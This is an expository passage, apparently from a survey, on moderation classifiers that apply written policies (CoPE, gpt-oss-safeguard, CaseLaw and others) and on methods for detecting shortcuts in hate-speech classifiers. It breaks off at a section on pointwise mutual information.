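Developers can combine the two routes from rule to classifier by training a language model on labelled posts, each paired with a policy, so that the model learns to apply whichever policy it receives. A platform could then edit the policy without retraining, and a small trained model would use little enough compute to check every post. This works only if the model uses the policy text, which ordinary training does little to encourage.

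### How a model can ignore the policy and still score well

If every training example contains the same policy, the policy text can't help predict which posts are prohibited, and the model can fit every label by learning from the posts alone. It will also do well on held-out posts as long as the test uses the same policy, so its failure to follow the policy text appears only when someone changes the policy.

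According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), developers typically train and test image classifiers within a single policy. This includes LlavaGuard, which its developers advertise as configurable. The Llama Guard family has the same limitation, which may be why Llama Guard 4 did worse with Bluesky's policy than the general model it is based on.

Training on several policies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a test pairs each of $N$ posts with several policies, and let $p_x$ be the share of those policies that prohibit post $x$. A model that ignores the policy can do no better than give each post its more common label, which results in an accuracy of

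$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max(p_x,\,1-p_x)$$

A model that ignores which of two policies it is given can still reach 95% average accuracy across both if the policies give different labels to 10% of the posts, but it can't exceed 50% if they give different labels to every post.

The next example has two policies of that kind. Policy A prohibits insulting people for their sex but allows insulting professions, and Policy B does the reverse.

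| Post | Policy in the prompt | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Men are trash" | A | Prohibited |
| "Men are trash" | B | Allowed |
| "Journalists are trash" | A | Allowed |
| "Journalists are trash" | B | Prohibited |

A model trained only on the two rows with policy A could learn to flag the word "men", and it would be wrong about both rows with policy B. With all four rows in the training data, a model that ignores the policy gets two right, and so does one that ignores the post. Checking whether the policy mentions sex or professions doesn't help either, because each policy mentions both. The model has to work out what the policy says about the group in the post.

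*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images. Its benchmark measures whether a model changes its decision about an image when a new policy requires a different decision, and part of the test uses policy definitions that were not used in training.

### CoPE: the same post under contradictory policies

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method called contradictory example training. Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label. The same text appears with different labels under different policies, and each label is correct for its policy.

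The method needs very specific policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive content about protected groups". A model can guess the label from general associations with offensiveness, which is the shortcut the method is meant to remove. If a policy instead defines violence and lists the protected groups, and the definition or the list is unusual, the model has to use the policy's text. Each CoPE policy therefore has a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. The researchers left out criteria that depend on information outside the content being classified, such as the author's intentions or whether a claim is true.

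To find ambiguities, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus reword each draft policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same texts under both versions. Where the labels differed, either the policy was unclear or SafetyKit's reading was unstable, so the researchers reviewed those texts by hand, corrected labels and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Mamaev and colleagues also used paraphrases in a similar way, but to measure a model's instability rather than to repair a policy. The procedure could not detect mistakes that SafetyKit made under both wordings, because the labels matched and nobody reviewed those texts, so CoPE may have learned these mistakes.

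The researchers wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. They then made four more versions of each, ranging from highly permissive to extremely strict, by adding or removing violations and exceptions, and worded each version differently. In some areas they also made three to five small variations of each version, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. That produced about 15 to 25 policies per area. After labelling the texts under each policy, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to output a single 1 or 0.

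Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that strict adherence to the policy is the only way to succeed on such data, which is true of the four-row example but not of policies that differ mainly in strictness. Suppose five policies range from permissive to strict, and each prohibits everything the more permissive ones do. Posts then fall into six types, according to how many of the policies prohibit them, from none to all five. If the types are equally common, two thirds of the posts have contradictory labels, yet a model that ignores the policy can reach 80% accuracy. A model that responds only to the policy's overall strictness, without applying its individual clauses, could do better still. The small variations are therefore the most useful part of the training data, since a model has to respond to a single clause to get them right.

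### What CoPE's results show

For the main tests, the researchers used texts and policy variations held out of training. The table shows F1 scores for CoPE, GPT-4o with the same policies, and ShieldGemma, a Google model with built-in definitions of harm. They didn't publish ShieldGemma's scores for areas outside its own categories, where it did poorly, because they considered the comparison unfair. Ethos is a public hate speech dataset.

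| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | Not published |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% |

CoPE matched or beat a much larger model in every row. CoPE did worst on harassment, and the researchers don't know whether the data or the difficulty of the concept was responsible. GPT-4o scored very low on harassment because it missed 83% of the violations, although everything it flagged was correct.

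These scores are weaker evidence that CoPE follows policies. ShieldGemma, which uses fixed definitions, came within two points of CoPE on Ethos, so a model can do well on that test without adapting to a policy. The held-out policies in the other tests are variations on CoPE's training policies, with the same format and labelling method. Chakrabarti and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model without contradictory examples or test CoPE with the policy removed. The most informative figure would be how often CoPE correctly changes its label when a single clause of the policy changes, but they report only overall scores.

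GPT-4o is also an old model to compare against. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and a compressed version of CoPE the same definitions, and the compressed CoPE scored lower on all four hate speech datasets, though only slightly lower on one.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview. Anyone can download the weights for its two versions, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer puts a policy in the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, whereas CoPE gives only the label.

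OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the general gpt-oss models they are based on. In the hardest test, each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The other two tests used public datasets, including ToxicChat, which consists of messages to a chatbot.

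| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The low figures in the first column partly reflect the scoring. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each prompt contained, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy. The additional training would then have raised accuracy per policy by about 6 points, from 80%, compared with gains of 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public datasets. The first test also provides the best evidence of the three that the models use the policies, because a single general notion of harm is unlikely to give the right answer for several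 policies at once.

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its internal version of the model reviews.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The criteria should cover both allowed and prohibited content. The four to six examples should also include both, and should be close to the boundary. Writers should avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. The guide also suggests asking the model to cite the rule it applied.

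The advice on length is harder to reconcile with specific rules. OpenAI's early testing suggested an optimum of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, though the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to a prompt caused "small but meaningful" losses in accuracy. Meta's policy, at more than 26,000 words, would be far too long. The guide recommends compressing each category of a long policy to 300 to 600 tokens, but Neumann and colleagues worry about this kind of compression. The guide gives no figures to support its optimum, and Majumdar and colleagues found that adding the enforcement details to Bluesky's policy improved every model on random posts. Platforms therefore have to test which details they can cut.

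### Does the label depend on the rule that was broken?

A direct way to test whether a model follows a policy is to delete the only rule that a text violates. The text is then allowed, so a model that applies the policy should change its answer. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test on DynaGuard-8B, a specialised model that applies user-written policies to chatbot conversations, and on a general model, Qwen3-4B, with and without written reasoning. Separately, they reordered the rules, which shouldn't affect any answer.

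| Model | F1 with complete policy | Changed to "safe" when the violated rule was deleted | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard had the highest accuracy with the rules in their original order but was the worst at detecting that the relevant rule had been removed. Without any policy, its F1 fell below 6%, as did that of the other models, so it apparently needed some list of rules to flag anything. But it often flagged the same texts whether or not the list prohibited them. Testing only with the whole policy removed would therefore have overstated how well it followed the rules.

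The 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning may overstate its performance. That model did poorly even with the complete policy, and Li and colleagues don't make clear whether texts it had already called safe count as changed. The comparison between DynaGuard and Qwen3-4B with reasoning is fairer, because their F1 scores were similar. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. To establish that, they would have had to test the model from which DynaGuard was trained, but they used Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters. They were also presenting a rival model, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in DynaGuard. The training data for their model never repeats a list of rules, and the model has to name the rule that a text violates.

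*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested language models that judge whether an AI agent acted safely. The models responded strongly when a strict policy replaced a lenient one, but they also changed some decisions when the policy was only reworded, even in clear cases. Each model's sensitivity to rewording depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive under one policy and the most sensitive under another, so a platform can't assume that a model that was stable under someone else's policy will be stable under its own.

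DynaGuard's failure shows that a model trained to follow policies can score well and still have this problem. None of these studies ran the deletion test on CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, so they don't show whether those models have it too.

### Asking ten questions

Developers can break a rule into simpler judgements instead of training a model to apply the whole rule. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text. The first two ask whether the text targets someone for a protected characteristic and whether it is hostile. Six others cover slurs, dehumanisation, blaming a group for social problems, calls for exclusion, threats, and incitement to violence. The remaining two ask whether the speaker endorses the message or only quotes it, and whether a reasonable member of the group would feel attacked.

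Each question goes to the model in a separate prompt with a short explanation and some examples. The prompts never ask whether the text is hate speech, so the model can't apply its general idea of hate speech. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches learned from a labelled dataset, then turns the ten answers into a label. Anyone can read the tree and see which answers led to a decision.

Seven of the eight models tested distinguished hateful texts from others better with the checklist than with a direct question on nearly every dataset. With Mistral 7B, for example, the AUC on HateXplain rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The researchers had trained the trees on other datasets, so the trees couldn't have learned HateXplain's particular labels. But the direct question came without examples or explanations, which may account for part of the improvement.

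The checklist compares less favourably with ordinary fine-tuning than Girón and colleagues suggest. They trained both methods on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. By my count, across eight models and three training datasets, the checklist had the higher average AUC on the other datasets in 8 of 24 comparisons and fine-tuning in 16. The claim that the checklist is more robust rests mainly on relative AUC, which divides a method's score on a new dataset by its score on the dataset it was trained on. This favours methods that score low on their training dataset. For the smallest model, trained on the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, the checklist had a relative AUC of 108% and fine-tuning 99%, but their average AUCs on the other datasets were 0.68 and 0.85 respectively.

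The checklist also doesn't apply a written rule. The tree learns from labels how to combine the answers, so it reproduces whatever rule the annotators followed. The question about protected targets had very little influence in the trees. Girón and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a text that dehumanises a group must already have a target. A platform that removed a group from its protected list and edited that question to match might therefore see hardly any change in its decisions. The answers can also be unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, the model classed "ain't shit" as a slur against women, although it is an ordinary insult. Answering ten prompts per text also takes a lot of computation, and the largest model needed 2.7 seconds for each text.

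Paschalides and colleagues combined the answers with a fixed rule taken from each definition instead of a learned tree, but this made results worse more often than it improved them. One reason may be that errors accumulate. Suppose a post is hateful only when two answers are "yes". If the model correctly gives each answer for 90% of hateful posts, and its errors are independent, it will find only 81% of those posts. Requiring both answers also makes false positives rarer. A learned tree can compensate for unreliable answers by departing from the written definition, whereas a fixed rule follows the definition and so depends on every answer being right.

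### Judging by similar past cases

A platform can also leave the rule out of the classifier and store past decisions instead. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) present CaseLaw, a system of this kind that they built for the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote). A model named NoteCap reduces each post, including any images, video and sound, to a structured summary that quotes the most suspicious passages and gives the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. A second model turns the summary into a vector, and the system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.

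Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post meets it. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case qualifies, the post goes to a human moderator. When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them, without changing the models.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. They then added four exemptions, including one for factual statements about one individual that don't generalise to a gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%.

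| Method | Average recall, original policy | Average recall, revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model with retrieved examples) | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |

Lu and colleagues don't say whether the competing methods received the revised policy or labels, so it isn't clear that those methods had a fair chance to adapt. If the fine-tuned model kept applying the old policy, it would still correctly label 77% of the posts whose labels hadn't changed, which make up 80% of the total, and a few of the others by luck. Its accuracy would then be 61% to 66%, close to the observed 65.6%. CaseLaw, by contrast, had a library with corrected labels. If the affected posts were evenly distributed, moderators had supplied about 8,000 new labels, so the system still needs labelling even though it avoids retraining. A fairer test would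 retrain the other models on the same labels.

Performance also depends heavily on the library and the summaries. Macro-F1 fell from 83.8 to 64.0 when the library had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000. It fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three quarters of the cases were near-duplicates. In a separate test with two labels, replacing NoteCap's summaries with the original text lowered precision and recall by about 20 points. The researchers trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it, so the system could perform poorly on a new rule that depends on a detail NoteCap doesn't record.

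Similarity to past cases can also be a shortcut. An attack and a denunciation that quotes it share most of their words, and past cases don't show which feature decided them. CaseLaw stores the moderators' reasons but doesn't use them in the vote. Majumdar and colleagues found that giving models similar examples produced more false positives than giving them random or typical ones. CaseLaw's summaries and thresholds may reduce this problem, but most of the evidence for that comes from one topic on one platform.

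Past decisions can also supplement a written rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two of the structured decision models that Paschalides and colleagues tested, with written rules, the five most similar past decisions, or both. Past decisions generally helped Jev choose the right rule, even when it already had all the rules. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts.

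### Generating examples from a written rule

A new rule has no past cases to train on, and violations may be rare, so developers can have a language model write the missing examples. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) did this at Meta for advertisements that misrepresent what the linked page offers. One model summarises the advertisement and the page as text, and a second decides from the summaries whether the advertisement violates the policy. To train the second model, they gave a third model the policy and real advertisements, and it wrote misleading versions of the summaries, harmless paraphrases and borderline cases.

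A classifier trained without any real violations achieved an F1 for violations within 0.2% of that of a classifier trained on all the data. All the violations in its training data were synthetic and all the allowed examples were based on real advertisements, so it could have learned to predict the label from traces of the generating model's style. That shortcut would have failed on the test set, which contained about 2,000 real advertisements with labels corrected by experts. It probably helped that a model had written all the summaries, including those of real advertisements. The result covers only one kind of violation, and hate speech depends more on exact wording, which a summary can lose.

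The same method could start from written lists of prohibited and allowed content. The allowed list should matter most for posts that resemble violations. In the invented example of 1,000 posts, a generator given only the prohibition would write more attacks such as "[group] are disgusting", which would strengthen the link between the two words and the label. If the allowed list included denunciations of such attacks, the generator could write hundreds of denunciations, and the shortcut would no longer fit the data. As with human annotators, this would help only if the generator labelled the denunciations correctly.

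## Which tests of a classifier's outputs reveal a shortcut?

To check whether adding generated denunciations to the training data removed the shortcut, a service can send the classifier new attacks and new denunciations and compare its answers. This test requires no access to the model or its training data, so outsiders can also run it on commercial services that keep both secret.

### Functional tests

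HateCheck is built on such comparisons. When Röttger and colleagues introduced it, they tested two BERT models, one trained on Davidson's tweets and one on Founta's, and two commercial services, Perspective API and SiftNinja. They used Perspective's score for attacks on identity because it is closer than the toxicity score to HateCheck's definition of hate speech. The table shows the percentage of cases that each classifier labelled correctly.

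| Type of case | Correct label | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Non-hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Dehumanising statements | Hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Negated hate | Non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
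| Harmless profanity | Non-hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All 3,728 cases | Both | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The rows are most informative in pairs. If a classifier flagged slurs at random, its accuracies on the first two rows would add up to about 100%, whatever share it flagged. None of the four exceeded that total, so there is no sign that any of them could tell a hateful slur from a reclaimed one. SiftNinja reached 79.8% on counter-speech only because it flagged very little, and it also missed 90% of the dehumanising statements.

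The two BERT models had almost the same macro-F1 on held-out tweets from their own datasets (70.8 and 70.3), but HateCheck revealed different weaknesses. On sentences that differed only in the group they named, the model trained on Davidson's data correctly classified 35% of those about women and 69% to 74% of those about every other group. The model trained on Founta's data did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. Since the models share an architecture, Röttger and colleagues attribute such differences to the training data. HateCheck can't show which feature of the data is responsible.

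Even within a single type of case, an average can hide a pattern. The model trained on Davidson's data correctly accepted 39.5% of the reclaimed uses of slurs overall, but that included 89.5% for one variant of the n-word and none for three slurs for gay people.

A good score on a functional test is weaker evidence than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing only rules out one particular weakness and doesn't prove a general ability. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases in training.

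Current models do far better than Perspective on counter-speech that quotes hate. Perspective wrongly flagged 84.4% of these cases, whereas MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the models Wang and Song tested in 2026, labelled 84.4% of them correctly. MiniMax's explanations for its 27 errors mentioned the quotation but still described the quoted words as objectionable. Smaller models are much less reliable. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Mistral 7B wrongly flagged 77% of these cases and Flan-T5 XL 85%, averaged over the definitions in the prompt.

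Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for classifiers, at least in real posts. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation models, four general language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The kappa between a system's labels and the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so a system that called every use reclaimed would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were right more often, and only with a prompt that defined both kinds of use.

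Another moderation model, WildGuard, flagged all of the reclaimed posts and nearly all of the derogatory ones. Its developers designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots, so it may have flagged the posts more because the kind of text was unfamiliar than because of the slurs. For three of the moderation models, Chance and Chang also counted any flag as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, but a post containing a reclaimed slur can break a rule for another reason, such as a threat.

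### Auditing commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table shows results on two of its four datasets. HateXplain consists of short posts with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

| Service | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Hate missed, HateXplain | Harmless posts flagged, SBIC | Hate missed, SBIC |
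|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service flagged more harmless posts in HateXplain and missed more hate in SBIC. Classifiers that react to explicit words should show this pattern, but the threshold also affects both kinds of error. On ToxiGen, for example, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.83, so it ranked the statements fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

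To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to the score by hiding words in various combinations. In the harmless ToxiGen statements that OpenAI's service flagged, the five words that contributed most were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". These word contributions are more direct evidence of a shortcut than an error rate is, although a word that contributes to false positives may also contribute to many correct decisions.

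Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false positives by cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9%, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. These figures are shares of the errors, so counter-speech's low share may only mean that the datasets contain little of it. The sorting also doesn't independently confirm the SHAP results, because the researchers looked at the SHAP values when assigning causes.

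### Replacing one identity term with another

HateCheck's templates compare groups in identical sentences. Researchers can do the same with any text by swapping its identity term. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, noticed that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%. They measure such differences with the counterfactual token fairness gap, the average change in score when another identity term replaces the original one:

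$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of copies of text $x$ with the identity term replaced by a different one. The gap for a dataset is the average gap over all its texts that contain an identity term.

Suppose a classifier gives these scores:

| Sentence | Score | Difference from the first sentence |
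|---|---|---|
| "My neighbour is gay" | 0.70 | |
| "My neighbour is straight" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "My neighbour is Muslim" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "My neighbour is Christian" | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The gap for the first sentence is (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.55) / 3, or 0.48. Calculating it doesn't require labeled sentences. But a large gap doesn't necessarily mean different decisions, because a service that removes only posts scoring above 0.8 would treat all four sentences alike.

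The gap also uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show which group's term gets the higher score. Hartmann and colleagues instead subtracted the score for the marginalised group from the score for a dominant one, so a negative result means the marginalised group's term raises the score. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for LGBTQIA+ terms as a whole.

A classifier may still use shortcuts even if swapping identity terms doesn't change its score. Garg and colleagues describe blindness, a method that replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier processes the text. Swapping listed terms then can't change the score, but the classifier may still flag every denunciation that quotes an insult. It may also respond to words associated with an identity, so a fair comparison for "Christians go to church" would be "Jews go to temple", which changes both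 the identity term and the place of worship.

Hartmann and colleagues may have encountered this limit with Google's service. They expected a strong bias against Muslims based on its error rates, but swapping identity terms didn't reveal one. They suggest that other words, such as "Islam", caused the errors.

A classifier can also be right to change its score when the group named in a sentence changes. Garg and colleagues don't require equal scores for pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which they call asymmetric counterfactuals, because only the first is a common insult. The moderation rule can also create an asymmetry. The guidelines of the Dynamically Generated dataset exclude men as targets, so "Women are trash" is hateful under them and "Men are trash" is not. A classifier that correctly scores them 1 and 0 has a gap of 1, the largest possible. Under Meta's policy, which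 protects both sexes, the same gap would indicate a mistake.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more generally that equal treatment isn't always fair. In one of their examples, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. A small gap between groups can even result from a shortcut. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that language models often treat groups equally because this is easier than working out whether their differences matter. Ten models did better when they had to identify the relevant difference before deciding. They were answering questions about fairness, but a moderation model might likewise ignore a clause that excludes dominant groups.

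Garg and colleagues deal with asymmetry mainly by measuring the gap on harmless comments, since most of these remain harmless after a swap. The gap is therefore better suited to finding wrongful flags than missed attacks. Fairness can improve on harmless text while worsening on toxic text. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), training on swapped examples made scores more even across groups for harmless phrases such as "hug [identity term]", but for toxic phrases such as "destroy [identity term]", it made them less even for almost every kind of group.

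### Good overall scores, bad scores for one group

Many classifiers output a score and leave the threshold to the user, so developers often compare them by AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, show how to break this figure down by group. They divide the test posts into a subgroup, the posts that mention a particular group, and a background, which contains all the others. They then calculate three AUCs:

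- Subgroup AUC compares prohibited and allowed posts within the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares prohibited background posts with allowed subgroup posts. It is low when harmless posts about the group get high scores.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares allowed background posts with prohibited subgroup posts. It is low when attacks on the group get low scores.

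Suppose a classifier gives 500 posts the following scores.

| Posts | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Background, allowed | 435 | 0.1 |
| Background, prohibited | 50 | 0.6 |
| Subgroup, allowed | 10 | 0.7 |
| Subgroup, prohibited | 5 | 0.9 |

The 55 prohibited and 445 allowed posts form 24,475 pairs. The classifier misorders only the 500 pairs that match one of the 50 prohibited background posts with one of the 10 harmless posts about the group, so its overall AUC is 0.98. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1.00, but the BPSN AUC is 0. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every harmless post about the group, and a threshold of 0.8 would miss every prohibited background post.

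Other failures lower the subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC. If the 10 harmless posts were denunciations and the classifier scored them 0.9, the same as the attacks, the subgroup AUC would fall to 0.5. If the classifier scored the five attacks on the group 0.05, the BNSP AUC would be 0.

All of these AUCs can be perfect even though the group's name raises the score. In the example, this would happen if the harmless posts about the group scored 0.4, since they would still rank below every prohibited post. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. For allowed posts it is

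$$\tfrac{1}{2} - P(\text{a random background post scores higher than a random subgroup post})$$

It would be 0.5 here, the maximum, and 0 when neither set tends to score higher. But it also misses some differences, such as when the subgroup's scores vary more than the background's but have the same average.

Unlike the swap test, these metrics compare different posts, so a low figure may partly reflect that posts about one group are harder to classify. Borkan and colleagues stress that the metrics also depend on correct labels. If annotators marked harmless posts about the group as toxic, the classifier's high scores for those posts would count as correct, and the results would not show the bias.

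### Holding out a whole source

A shortcut that works throughout a dataset also works on held-out posts from that dataset, so testing on those posts doesn't reveal it. Leave-one-dataset-out testing addresses this by training a classifier on all datasets except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating until each dataset has been left out once. It requires retraining, so only people with the training data can use it.

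In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. The study used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four language models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

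Results varied widely around the average. For each of six datasets, Fomin compared accuracy on held-out prompts with and without the dataset's other prompts in the training data. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also depended on the underlying model. On one held-out dataset, the classifier based on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one based on the smallest model caught none.

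Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognised a prompt's source could predict its label from that alone. This can't fully explain the difference, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both. A drop in performance doesn't show whether those datasets have other peculiarities that predict the label or whether their attacks are hard to recognise without similar examples.

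The method can also miss a shortcut that works in every dataset. For example, if "gay" appears mostly in hateful posts in all of a developer's datasets, a classifier that relies on the word will still do well on whichever one the developer leaves out.

A random sample of real posts avoids the biases that come from searching for hate, so it shows more accurately how often a classifier would be wrong in practice. *HateDay* (2024) annotates a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four countries. But mistakes on rare posts such as denunciations would hardly affect a classifier's score on this sample, as with the random test sets in the invented example.

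### Shortcut or permissible reading?

All of these methods depend on a definition. Most of them compare a classifier's output with a correct answer, which the definition determines. For the swap test, someone has to use the definition to decide which swaps should leave the label unchanged. If the classifier's own rule is underspecified, an unexpected output may come from a shortcut or from a reading that the rule allows.

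All four of Wang and Song's models shared some errors on HateCheck, mostly flagging abuse of individuals or unprotected groups as hate speech. The prompt didn't define hate speech, so the models may have been consistently applying a broader definition rather than using a shortcut. Comparing models doesn't settle the matter either. Girón and colleagues cite findings that language models often disagree markedly about the same content, but an open rule may permit several of the conflicting answers.

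People who check the errors by hand face the same uncertainty. When Hartmann and colleagues reviewed posts that the services had supposedly flagged by mistake, they considered 2% to 13% of them hateful after all and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found that four moderation classifiers were not robust to small automatic changes in a text, but notes that some of the changes may have altered how harmful the text was.

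Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to judge. Chance and Chang's annotators labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a moderation model usually can't know. The models' policies also differ. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs, so flagging a reclaimed one plausibly follows from a literal reading. Llama Guard 3's policy covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which arguably excludes reclaimed uses, though the policy doesn't mention them.

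Researchers can reduce the mismatch by relabelling a test to fit the classifier's definition, as Khurana and colleagues did, or by writing the test from the policy. *HateModerate* (2023) does the latter, using Facebook's written policies to test classifiers. Neither approach determines the right label for posts that the rule leaves undecided.

When a model receives its rule in a prompt, adding the missing clause is a better test. If the model was only reading an open rule strictly, a clause permitting reclaimed slurs should lower its scores for reclaimed uses but not for derogatory ones. If it reacts to slurs regardless of the rule, neither score should change much. When Chance and Chang added such a clause to ShieldGemma's policy, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing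 the two. However, the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the clause may have had some of the intended effect.

A classifier trained only on labels isn't given a written rule, so testers can't edit a clause and see whether its outputs change. If it flags reclaimed slurs, its outputs alone can't show whether it ignores context or has correctly learned that its annotators considered every slur a violation. To find out, testers have to check how the annotators labelled such posts.

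## What can the training data and the model's internals reveal?

Anyone with access to the training data can look up how annotators labelled reclaimed slurs or quoted insults. They can also count how often particular words appear in texts labelled as prohibited. If they have the classifier's weights, they can examine how it represents a text before it assigns a label.

### Words that predict the label

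A common measure of how strongly a word $t$ predicts a label $c$ is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(t,c)=\log_2\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

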